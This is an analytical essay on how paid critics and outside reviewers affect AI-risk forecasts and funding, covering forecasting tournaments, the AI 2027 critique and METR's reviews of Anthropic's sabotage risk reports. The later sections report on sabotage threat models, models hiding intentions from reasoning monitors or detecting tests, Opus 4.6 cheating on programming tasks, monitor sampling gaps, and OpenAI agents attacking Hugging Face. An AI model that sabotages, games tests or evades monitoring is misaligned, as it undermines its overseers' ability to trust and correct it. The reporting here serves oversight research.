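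A more basic problem is that people struggle to put numbers on very unlikely events. In a separate survey, the institute found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among people who had already thought about these risks or were used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a thousandfold effect would be much larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

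### Choosing people who disagreed

The institute's next study dealt with some of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

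The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, referred by others in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The funder therefore had a say in who would defend a view close to its own, but this also made it harder for the funder to dismiss the result by arguing that its side had weak advocates.

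The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the course of the project, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Even that may overstate the effect of the debate, because many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project, and people selected for extreme views tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again.

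The institute found moderate evidence against the theory that the two sides had misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics' summary of that position left this claim out. Nate Soares had made the same claim in his review of Carlsmith's report. The omission could matter more than missing a technical detail, because the claim affects which outcome a forecaster treats as the default.

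The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would be better than people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

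That disagreement matters to funders because, if the skeptics are right, people will probably have centuries to notice and fix what is going wrong, and money spent today may do little good. But some of the agreement arose because the thousand-year question covered a wider range of disasters than the question about 2100, which made it easier to believe that one would happen.

### What an answer would be worth

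The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which here meant questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's estimates of catastrophe as much as possible. The institute scored the proposed questions by their value of information, meaning how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a later project that scores questions written by AI models, give the logarithmic version:

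$$\text{VOI} = H(p) - qH(p_1) - (1-q)H(p_0)$$

Here $p$ is someone's current estimate of the risk and $q$ is the chance that the answer turns out to be yes. The person's estimate will become $p_1$ after a yes and $p_0$ after a no. The function $H$ measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

It equals 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

The data the Forecasting Research Institute released as *adversarial-collab* include a skeptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3%. One forecasting question was whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance but would still put the risk at 3% if it happened. The question was therefore no use for revising Eve's estimate, even though the event might be alarming.

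Suppose instead that a yes would have raised Eve's estimate to 10%. To be consistent, Eve would have to lower it after a no:

$$p_0 = \frac{0.03 - 0.15 \times 0.10}{0.85} \approx 0.018$$

Eve's current uncertainty is 0.194 bits. After the answer, it would average

$$0.15 \times 0.469 + 0.85 \times 0.128 \approx 0.179$$

The question is then worth about 0.015 bits. An oracle who revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.194 bits of Eve's uncertainty, so this question is about 8% as informative. If Eve had given the cyberattacks only a 1% chance, the figure would drop to about 0.4%, because the answer would almost certainly be no and Eve would learn very little from it.

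At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The skeptics mostly weren't persuaded by theory, but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if developers went years without producing such a system.

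Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that one of its best questions would close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents, or about 5%. This is partly because the gap is measured in percentage points, so a question can matter a lot to both sides without bringing them much closer. For example, a concerned participant at 20% might go to 24% after a dangerous finding and 14% without one, while a skeptic at 0.5% might go to 1.5% or 0.25%. The dangerous finding triples the skeptic's estimate, yet the gap grows from 19.5 points to 22.5. Only the reassuring answer narrows it, to about 14 points. If the two people also agreed on how likely the finding was, the gap would not change on average.

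The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment and alignment research, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress are often debated but weren't strong cruxes for either side. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but no one will change their mind if everyone waits for others to do so first.

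Readers debated what the stalemate meant. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain than someone who expects things to continue. Another thought this was probably right, but said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If people with good forecasting records still put the risk near 0.1% after hearing such an argument, this reader thought, it probably isn't good enough to overcome that presumption. The reader added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

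### Open Philanthropy's money

Schukraft said in the announcement of the essay contest's winners that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament specifically. In December 2022, after the tournament had ended but before the institute published the results, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute, totaling $6.3 million over three years, for future research. The $75,000 prize for "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" came the next year.

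The award was 50% larger than the top essay prize. It was also unusual, because Open Philanthropy was saying that other people's forecasts had challenged its views more than any of the 135 essays it had just judged. But it didn't say whether it had changed any of its own numbers in response. The prize can't have caused the tournament, which had finished almost a year earlier, and it added only about 1% to what the institute was already due to receive.

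The institute has a reason not to embarrass Open Philanthropy, the large donor it depends on, but there is no sign that this softened the results, which were very awkward for Open Philanthropy. The tournament's funders did influence one question. They worried that discussing engineered pathogens in detail could spread dangerous ideas, so the institute left a question about a catastrophe from such pathogens out of the main tournament and asked it in a survey afterwards.

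### Did a grant change?

No AI grant can be traced to either study. The clearest use of the results by someone at Open Philanthropy is about biology. Matt Clancy, a research fellow there, asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science in general. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it could also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. He treated the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger.

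Clancy's answer on whether to speed up science depended on which group he believed. The experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of extinction from such technology about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts made speeding up science a mistake for anyone who valued humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, only someone who valued the distant future enormously would object. Clancy leaned toward believing the superforecasters, and therefore toward supporting faster science.

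This is rung three of the ladder, because the forecasts shaped an analysis that bears directly on funding. Clancy doesn't credit the tournament with any particular grant, and his report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent Open Philanthropy's views. His analysis also shows that learning the two groups disagreed wasn't enough, because a funder still has to decide whom to trust, and the debate had done little to help with that.

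There is a good reason why the skeptics' low estimates of AI risk might not have changed AI grants. When the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to imagine a world that spent nothing on any of these risks and divide $50 billion among them.

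Their estimates support that choice, at least for someone who cares mainly about extinction. The superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and about 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Toby Ord had put existential catastrophe over roughly the next century at 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pathogens. A funder who switched from Ord's numbers to the superforecasters' would worry less overall, but would think AI was even more important compared with pathogens. The obvious reason to cut spending on AI would be to move the money out of existential risk altogether, into something like malaria nets.

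The institute's main goal may also not have been to change grants. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that people in policy debates assume these risks are large enough to matter but rarely say what they believe. The institute wanted to record what experts and accurate forecasters believed, while accepting that both groups might be wrong.

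### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the superforecasters had done badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

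| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Much the same progress in AI lay behind all four outcomes, so the questions were not independent. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column as if they were favors the experts by about 65 to 1. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the average probabilities favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

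The superforecasters did better on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

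This weakens the challenge that Open Philanthropy rewarded. The superforecasters' record of being right gave readers a reason to take their low estimates seriously, even if their arguments were unpersuasive. Karger and colleagues' tournament tested whether that record extended to subjects like AI, and the superforecasters did no better than the specialists.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about long-run risks. That result gives no support for using short-run accuracy to judge whether the experts are right about extinction. The test was limited, since many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and only some were about AI.

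The tournament gives some idea of how much the skeptics should change their estimates if AI progresses faster. In a survey after it ended, 78 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The AI experts who answered gave 2% and 6%. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 should therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be lower than the experts' original 2%. The two groups disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do, so a mathematics test can't settle their disagreement.

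There are two reasons to go higher than 1%. AGI that arrives well before 2070 leaves less time to make it safe, and a forecaster who badly misjudged how fast AI would improve should probably be less confident about what it will do next. Neither reason makes it obvious how much higher to go. According to the Longterm Wiki, the institute now also collects monthly forecasts about AI from a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

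## Individual critics who were funded or employed

The forecasting studies paid skeptics to argue for a few weeks or months. A salary or longer grant gives a critic years to work, but also a reason to please the funder. The philosopher David Thorstad has been funded this way for much of the time since 2020. He was the reviewer who put the risk in Joe Carlsmith's report at 0.00002%, and he writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, formerly called *Ineffective Altruism*.

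### Paid to study longtermism

According to Thorstad's CV, he finished a doctorate at Harvard in May 2020 and joined the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, two months later. He stayed until August 2023, when he became an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. In October 2025 he told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the *Into AI Safety* podcast, that the money for his Oxford post had come primarily from effective altruists. He also had a grant at the time from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley, and said he had taken many grants like it. He didn't say how much any of these grants paid.

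He took the institute's post at the height of the pandemic mostly because it was a job, and it came with work on longtermism. The institute doesn't seem to have hired him to be a skeptic, but he now argues against strong longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future matters more than anything else people could do today. He might never have studied the subject without the post, so the movement's money probably produced a critic it wouldn't otherwise have had, which is a larger effect than most of the contest prizes had.

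One small grant paid explicitly for criticism. In *Reflective altruism*, a 2023 request on the funding site Manifund, Thorstad asked for $1,000 to run his blog for two years. He spent about $550 a year on web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech software, and promised not to take a salary. He warned donors that if they thought near-term existential risk was very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born."

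Austin Chen of Manifund gave Thorstad $2,000 within 12 hours. Chen disagreed with him about many things but thought his work helped keep the movement honest. Chen later wondered whether he had been too hasty and should have given $1,000, since he had been comparing the request with much larger grants.

Haimes estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024, which works out to about $2,000 every eight minutes. Comparing that spending with $2,000 alone is unfair to funders, because Thorstad's salary and his other grants also supported skeptical work. Grant databases record a project's topic but not the grantee's views, so they don't distinguish a skeptic funded to build a test for AI models from any other grantee. Nobody seems to have published a count that avoids this problem.

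A generous estimate can include the $225,000 that Open Philanthropy paid the winners of its 2023 essay contest, its separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, and one year's share of its grants to the institute. Much of that money didn't go to skeptics, and the total is still less than 2% of $136 million.

### What Thorstad argues

The singularity hypothesis is the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. Haimes gave the example of a system that takes two months to design a better version of itself, which then needs only one month to design the next. If every later step also takes half as long as the one before, the steps add up to

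$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

months, and an unlimited number of improvements fits into that time.

In his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the kind of growth the hypothesis assumes usually slows, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In Haimes's example, if each version does research twice as fast but the next improvement is also twice as hard to find, every step takes two months and progress doesn't accelerate. The dispute is therefore about whether AI's research ability would grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Many skeptics object instead that nobody can define intelligence, which Thorstad thinks is a weak reply. As the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out, one could make the same argument about any bundle of reasoning tests, and calling the result something other than intelligence wouldn't make it reassuring.

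Thorstad says he chose to criticize this argument around 2021 because Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had defended it seriously enough to deserve a reply, not because it was the most popular one. He thought it was already losing favor, so he can't take credit for its later decline. Some readers told him there were better reasons to worry about AI. Others said they had only ever meant that AI would keep improving until it matched people, which they call the weak singularity hypothesis. He regards this as backpedaling, and it may be. But the weaker claim could still be alarming if true, and he accepts that it needs a separate discussion.

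His other main argument concerns people who think existential risk is very high. If humanity faces the same risk $r$ of extinction in every century, the number of further centuries it can expect to survive is

$$\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk $r$ is 20% per century, the expected future is four centuries long. Removing all the risk from the present century raises that to five. The gain is exactly one century whatever $r$ is, which is valuable but not the astronomical amount that longtermists usually have in mind.

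Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the risk falls steeply once humanity gets through the present danger. If it drops from 20% this century to 0.002% per century afterward, the expected future is 40,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 10,000 more. Thorstad calls this steep fall the time of perils hypothesis and doesn't find the arguments for it convincing. One argument is that settling space would protect humanity. The most popular is that an extremely capable AI would guard people against every other danger, but he says this relies on the singularity hypothesis.

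A longtermist could answer that some safety work has lasting effects. Halving the risk in every century, from 20% to 10%, raises the expected length of the future from four centuries to nine. That gain is still modest, and it requires today's work to keep protecting people for as long as they exist.

Thorstad doesn't believe the risk is 20%. *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk* summarizes his view that an existential catastrophe from any source is much less likely than many effective altruists think. He is more concerned about poverty and preventable disease. At his figure of $5,000 to save a life, Open Philanthropy's 2024 AI safety spending could have saved about 27,000 people. He hasn't been credited with changing any of that spending.

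### The AI 2027 bounties

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, also describes the kind of accelerating growth that Thorstad criticizes. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. Thorstad found it disheartening because he thought its authors could do well-grounded research but had presented much weaker work as a story.

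The AI Futures Project offered to pay people who found fault with its work. According to its *About Us* page, it would pay $100 for an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The project gets most of its money from one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was also supporting one of the project's critics.

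The AI Futures Project also offered to bet. In its roundup of reactions to *AI 2027*, it announced that Jan Kulveit would pay $800 if the scenario proved as accurate as an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, and would receive $100 if it didn't. Kulveit has to be more than 89% confident that the scenario will be less accurate to expect a profit. A bet avoids one problem with prizes, because the critic's payment depends on what happens and not on whether he persuaded the people he criticized. But he has to wait until 2028, and neither side will learn much about the reasoning from the result.

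### titotal's critique

The most thorough critic was a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), he said he had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading. He spent his spare time going through the model behind its dates, only about 300 lines of code, and wrote a critique almost as long as AI 2027's own explanation of the model.

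The model predicts when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task their best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version starts from the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long people need for it. In early 2025 this was 15 minutes. The authors gave about 40% to 45% probability to growth in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is Haimes's series with a gentler slope, and its total is also finite:

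$$\frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

After less than four years, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length, however short the tasks were at the start. Peter Johnson, another critic, tested this by starting the model at 15 nanoseconds. Using the authors' central estimates, and Lifland's assumption that a superhuman coder can handle tasks that take ten working years, a start 60 billion times lower delays its arrival by only about eight months. If each doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. (Neither figure allows for AI speeding up its own development.)

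The authors replied that nobody should apply the curve to "a sloth with an abacus", because the trend and the reasoning behind it cover only recent AI. That is a fair response to the nanosecond example, but the exercise still showed that the date depended far more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured starting point. The authors agreed to make the influence of the curve's shape clearer.

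titotal also complained that the original model treated the 10% figure as certain, though it was one of the most important numbers. He also objected to one of the authors' arguments for accelerating growth, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that shorter delays could make recent progress look faster than it really was, which was a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland, who had checked titotal's draft for factual errors, agreed to delete the argument.

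### What $500 bought

The AI 2027 authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Lifland first replied in June 2025 that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the authors' overall forecast significantly, but he later added that it might be. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, gave figures for the version of the model that titotal had focused on. Fixing all the problems titotal and Johnson had found, plus a few smaller ones the authors found themselves, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

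Nine of those 27 months came from fixing one bug, which titotal had found in the code that models how much AI speeds up AI research. This is clearly rung three on the ladder, and one of the few cases in which a critic of AI forecasts can show that his work changed a number. Correcting the bug was an improvement whether or not the later date proves more accurate.

His main objection, to accelerating growth, did not persuade Lifland, who decided after more thought that he should have given such growth more weight. Lifland argued that an AI better than people at everything can do tasks of any length that people can do, so its score on this measure is infinite, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. The argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it gives little indication of when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. It would hold equally well if doublings began to speed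 up only when AI could already do a year's work. Lifland's second argument does address this. He thinks the skills for a 1,000-year project are nearly the same as those for a 2,000-year project, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted that this would apply to AI trained on examples, because examples of long projects are scarce.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such models. titotal refused to offer one of his own because he thought precise dates would make people overconfident. The authors replied that people have to guess anyway when making decisions such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. The bounties were easier to win for someone who agreed with the authors about this. The bounty for an alternative scenario was five times what titotal received for his critique. He did write a scenario, *Slopworld*,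 but said it wasn't a forecast.

No decision outside the project can be traced to the critique. Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that he did so because of events since publication. The $500 can't explain much of titotal's effort. If he spent 100 hours on the critique, he earned $5 an hour, and he said he wrote it because a forecast he thought was bad had reached millions of people.

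### Does the money keep critics quiet?

Funded critics may fear losing their next grant and avoid discussing who funds them, and funders may choose critics they find agreeable. Defenders of such funding usually reply that unpaid critics lack time and access.

Thorstad's case helps test the worry about silence. While he was still at the Oxford institute, he began a series of posts about billionaire philanthropy. One post, *Billionaire philanthropy part 7 donor discretion*, names Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz as donors with great influence over what the movement funds, and argues that wealthy philanthropists have conservative biases. In an interview with Haimes, Thorstad mentioned his Survival and Flourishing Fund grant and said that donors should spend less on existential risk. That he had the grant after years of criticism counts against the idea that funders always cut off their critics.

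He is less frank when he thinks his job is at stake. In the same interview, he declined to give his opinion of an agreement that the Trump administration had offered his university, explaining that he didn't have tenure. His openness about effective altruism therefore suggests that he doesn't think its funders can do him much harm, which may be because they tolerate criticism or because he has a university salary. A researcher whose whole income comes from those funders is in a weaker position.

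Two such researchers said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors after publishing a paper that criticized how their field studies existential risk. Senior colleagues had worried that Open Philanthropy might stop funding them or their institutes. One of the two later said that the colleagues' reasons were unconvincing and that their own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. Another forum user noted that Open Philanthropy kept making grants to an institute where one of them worked. If these accounts are right, cautious colleagues discouraged criticism without the funder asking them to or threatening anyone.

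The worry about agreeable critics has more support. Thorstad introduced his blog by saying that he shared many of the movement's views and methods. He had organized almost a dozen workshops on its research and consulted for Open Philanthropy. One reader complained that his posts on climate change defended the movement's usual position, and suggested that he rename the blog. Chen, who paid for the blog, agreed with some of its criticisms. A funder can choose critics like this in good faith, because people who share its methods are easier for it to take seriously.

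Thorstad thinks the bigger problem is that donors decide how many people work on a subject. If they pay 200 people to study AI risk and four turn out to be skeptics, all 200 may be honest, but the field will still produce far more work on one side than the other, even if the four are protected from retaliation.

titotal's case supports only part of the reply about time and access. He had access without being paid, because the code was public and Lifland answered his questions. But he had to work in his spare time, and his critique appeared more than two months after the scenario, which had attracted almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, and none of them seems to have caught the bug. Paying one programmer to spend a week on those 300 lines beforehand would probably have cost more than the two bounties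 combined, but the first million readers might have seen a later date.

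## Outside reviewers of AI companies' safety claims

titotal found the bug in the AI 2027 model because its authors had published the code. AI companies keep most of the evidence about their own models private, so an outsider who wants to check whether a model is safe usually needs the company's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, see some of this evidence and publish a review.

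### An answer that Anthropic had to correct

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's policy was going to require something similar for more capable models, so in 2025 the company practiced on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting the data Anthropic uses to train its next model.

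According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began its official review in August 2025. It saw the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review and some of the data behind the company's tests.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was about the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out as it works, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing down such intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

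The review probably caused this correction, because Anthropic had already given the opposite answer and had no obvious reason to check it again. It may also have affected how Anthropic trains its models, which would be rung four of the ladder. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR shares the credit with Anthropic's internal reviewers, and Anthropic said it had also learned a great deal from drafting the report.

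METR's list of objections also got shorter, from 23 (six significant) in an earlier draft of its review to 12 (three significant) in the final version.

In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, METR praised the report as an important precedent and agreed with its overall conclusion. METR found that conclusion unsurprising, so this wasn't a hard test. It also had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training between models, which it couldn't directly verify. METR can't publish the answers it received about its assumptions, and although it had wanted to check them by interviewing employees, it had interviewed only one when it published.

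### The second sabotage report

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report, this one for Claude Opus 4.6, though its policy didn't yet require one. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for requiring one. It published the report on February 10, 2026, and METR's official review began the next day. METR finished in March, when the public had already been using the model for weeks, so the review can't have influenced the decision to release it.

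METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes similar access to the first time, including answers to more than two dozen questions. METR gave these verdicts on Anthropic's main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Significant problems with the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals of its own | Agree | No |
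| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | No |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Yes |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning, along with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Yes |
| Overall, the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agree | Yes |

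METR agreed that Anthropic had found nothing (second row), but the uncertain verdict in the third row makes that agreement less reassuring. A clean result means little if the tests would probably have missed the problem, and the same is true of a criticism contest in which no one finds a fatal flaw.

METR had two reasons for doubt. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Anthropic hadn't analyzed in depth how this affected their behavior. Opus 4.6 had also cheated on METR's programming tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though METR hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. Cheating is far less serious than sabotage, but if Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behavior, they might have missed more.

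METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed in the end that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but following up with people who gave the worrying answer may also have pressured them to change it, and METR couldn't tell how much.

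Neither objection was new. METR's 2025 review had warned that Opus 4 might recognize tests, and had recommended finding ways to set upper limits on the abilities of later models. METR (2026) still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a public model, but a reviewer who had to decide before release wouldn't have it.

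### What Anthropic revised

METR sent Anthropic a draft on February 25 and received a revised report on March 3. In response, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Judging by METR's descriptions, Anthropic could have dealt with nearly all eight by explaining its reasoning more fully. For example, Anthropic had originally argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, and METR had replied that they could also come from earlier stages of training.

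Six significant objections remained, and most of them called for new experiments or better measurements. The Centre for Effective Altruism had responded to its anonymous critic similarly, mostly accepting the suggestions that took little effort. Anthropic had only a week to revise the report, too little time for major experiments, so a fairer test is whether the same objections appear in its next reports.

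One remaining objection was that the 2026 report left an assumption out of the list on which its conclusions depended. The 2025 report had assumed that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR wanted this assumption restored, which required adding only a sentence or two.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and detects any sabotage in them, a model that commits sabotage in one session has a 90% chance of escaping notice. A model that does so in seven sessions has a 48% chance of escaping notice every time. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has adopted the recommendation.

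### Who controlled the text

Anthropic chose what to redact from its own report. METR saw all five redacted passages and thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. The exception was some information in one passage, which METR thought Anthropic could have published with little harm to itself.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could also redact METR's review. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from later agreements.

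A company with a veto over a review can suppress unfavorable findings, and reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. The veto doesn't by itself make a favorable review less believable, because the company would have let that review through anyway. Anthropic reduced the risk of suppression by letting METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Softened criticism is harder to prevent and harder for outsiders to detect.

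METR also downgraded or withdrew three objections to the Opus 4.6 report because of private answers from Anthropic. These answers probably made the review more accurate, but readers can't check most of them, so they have to rely more on METR's judgment.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks on February 24, while METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish a risk report every three to six months. It says it will work toward having outsiders review these reports, but it has to get an outside review only if both of these conditions hold:

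- The report covers a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies also decide whether a report meets the conditions. If Anthropic published a nearly complete report on an extremely capable model, it wouldn't need an outside review, even if few readers had the time or skill to check the report.

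When the policy does require a review, its terms are better than those METR had in March. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review, so a veto over a critical review would break the policy.

The timing is less satisfactory, because management will usually have decided before the formal review starts, although it may have heard informal outside advice. Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve a report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the review before the board considers the report, but the policy doesn't oblige the company to answer the reviewers or to delay a model because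 of what they find.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company and can choose some of its directors. The trust can now request an outside review even if the two conditions aren't met, and it must approve the reviewers. This changes the rules by letting people outside management start a review. However, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows reviews requested by the trust to be kept private, so the public might learn nothing from them.

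Anthropic has also used outside review under the new policy. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in the company's February 2026 risk report and published its findings in May. METR again wrote two versions and again expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

### The review of OpenAI's incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyze the attack. They published 91 pages on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

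METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms that OpenAI set. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions to answer, mostly about which models took part, what instructions the models had and how they reasoned. OpenAI had added one question, about whether the design of the test contributed to the behavior.

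The agreement excluded some of the most important questions, including how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were any good. METR had recently argued that investigations of this kind should cover how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's terms left out both.

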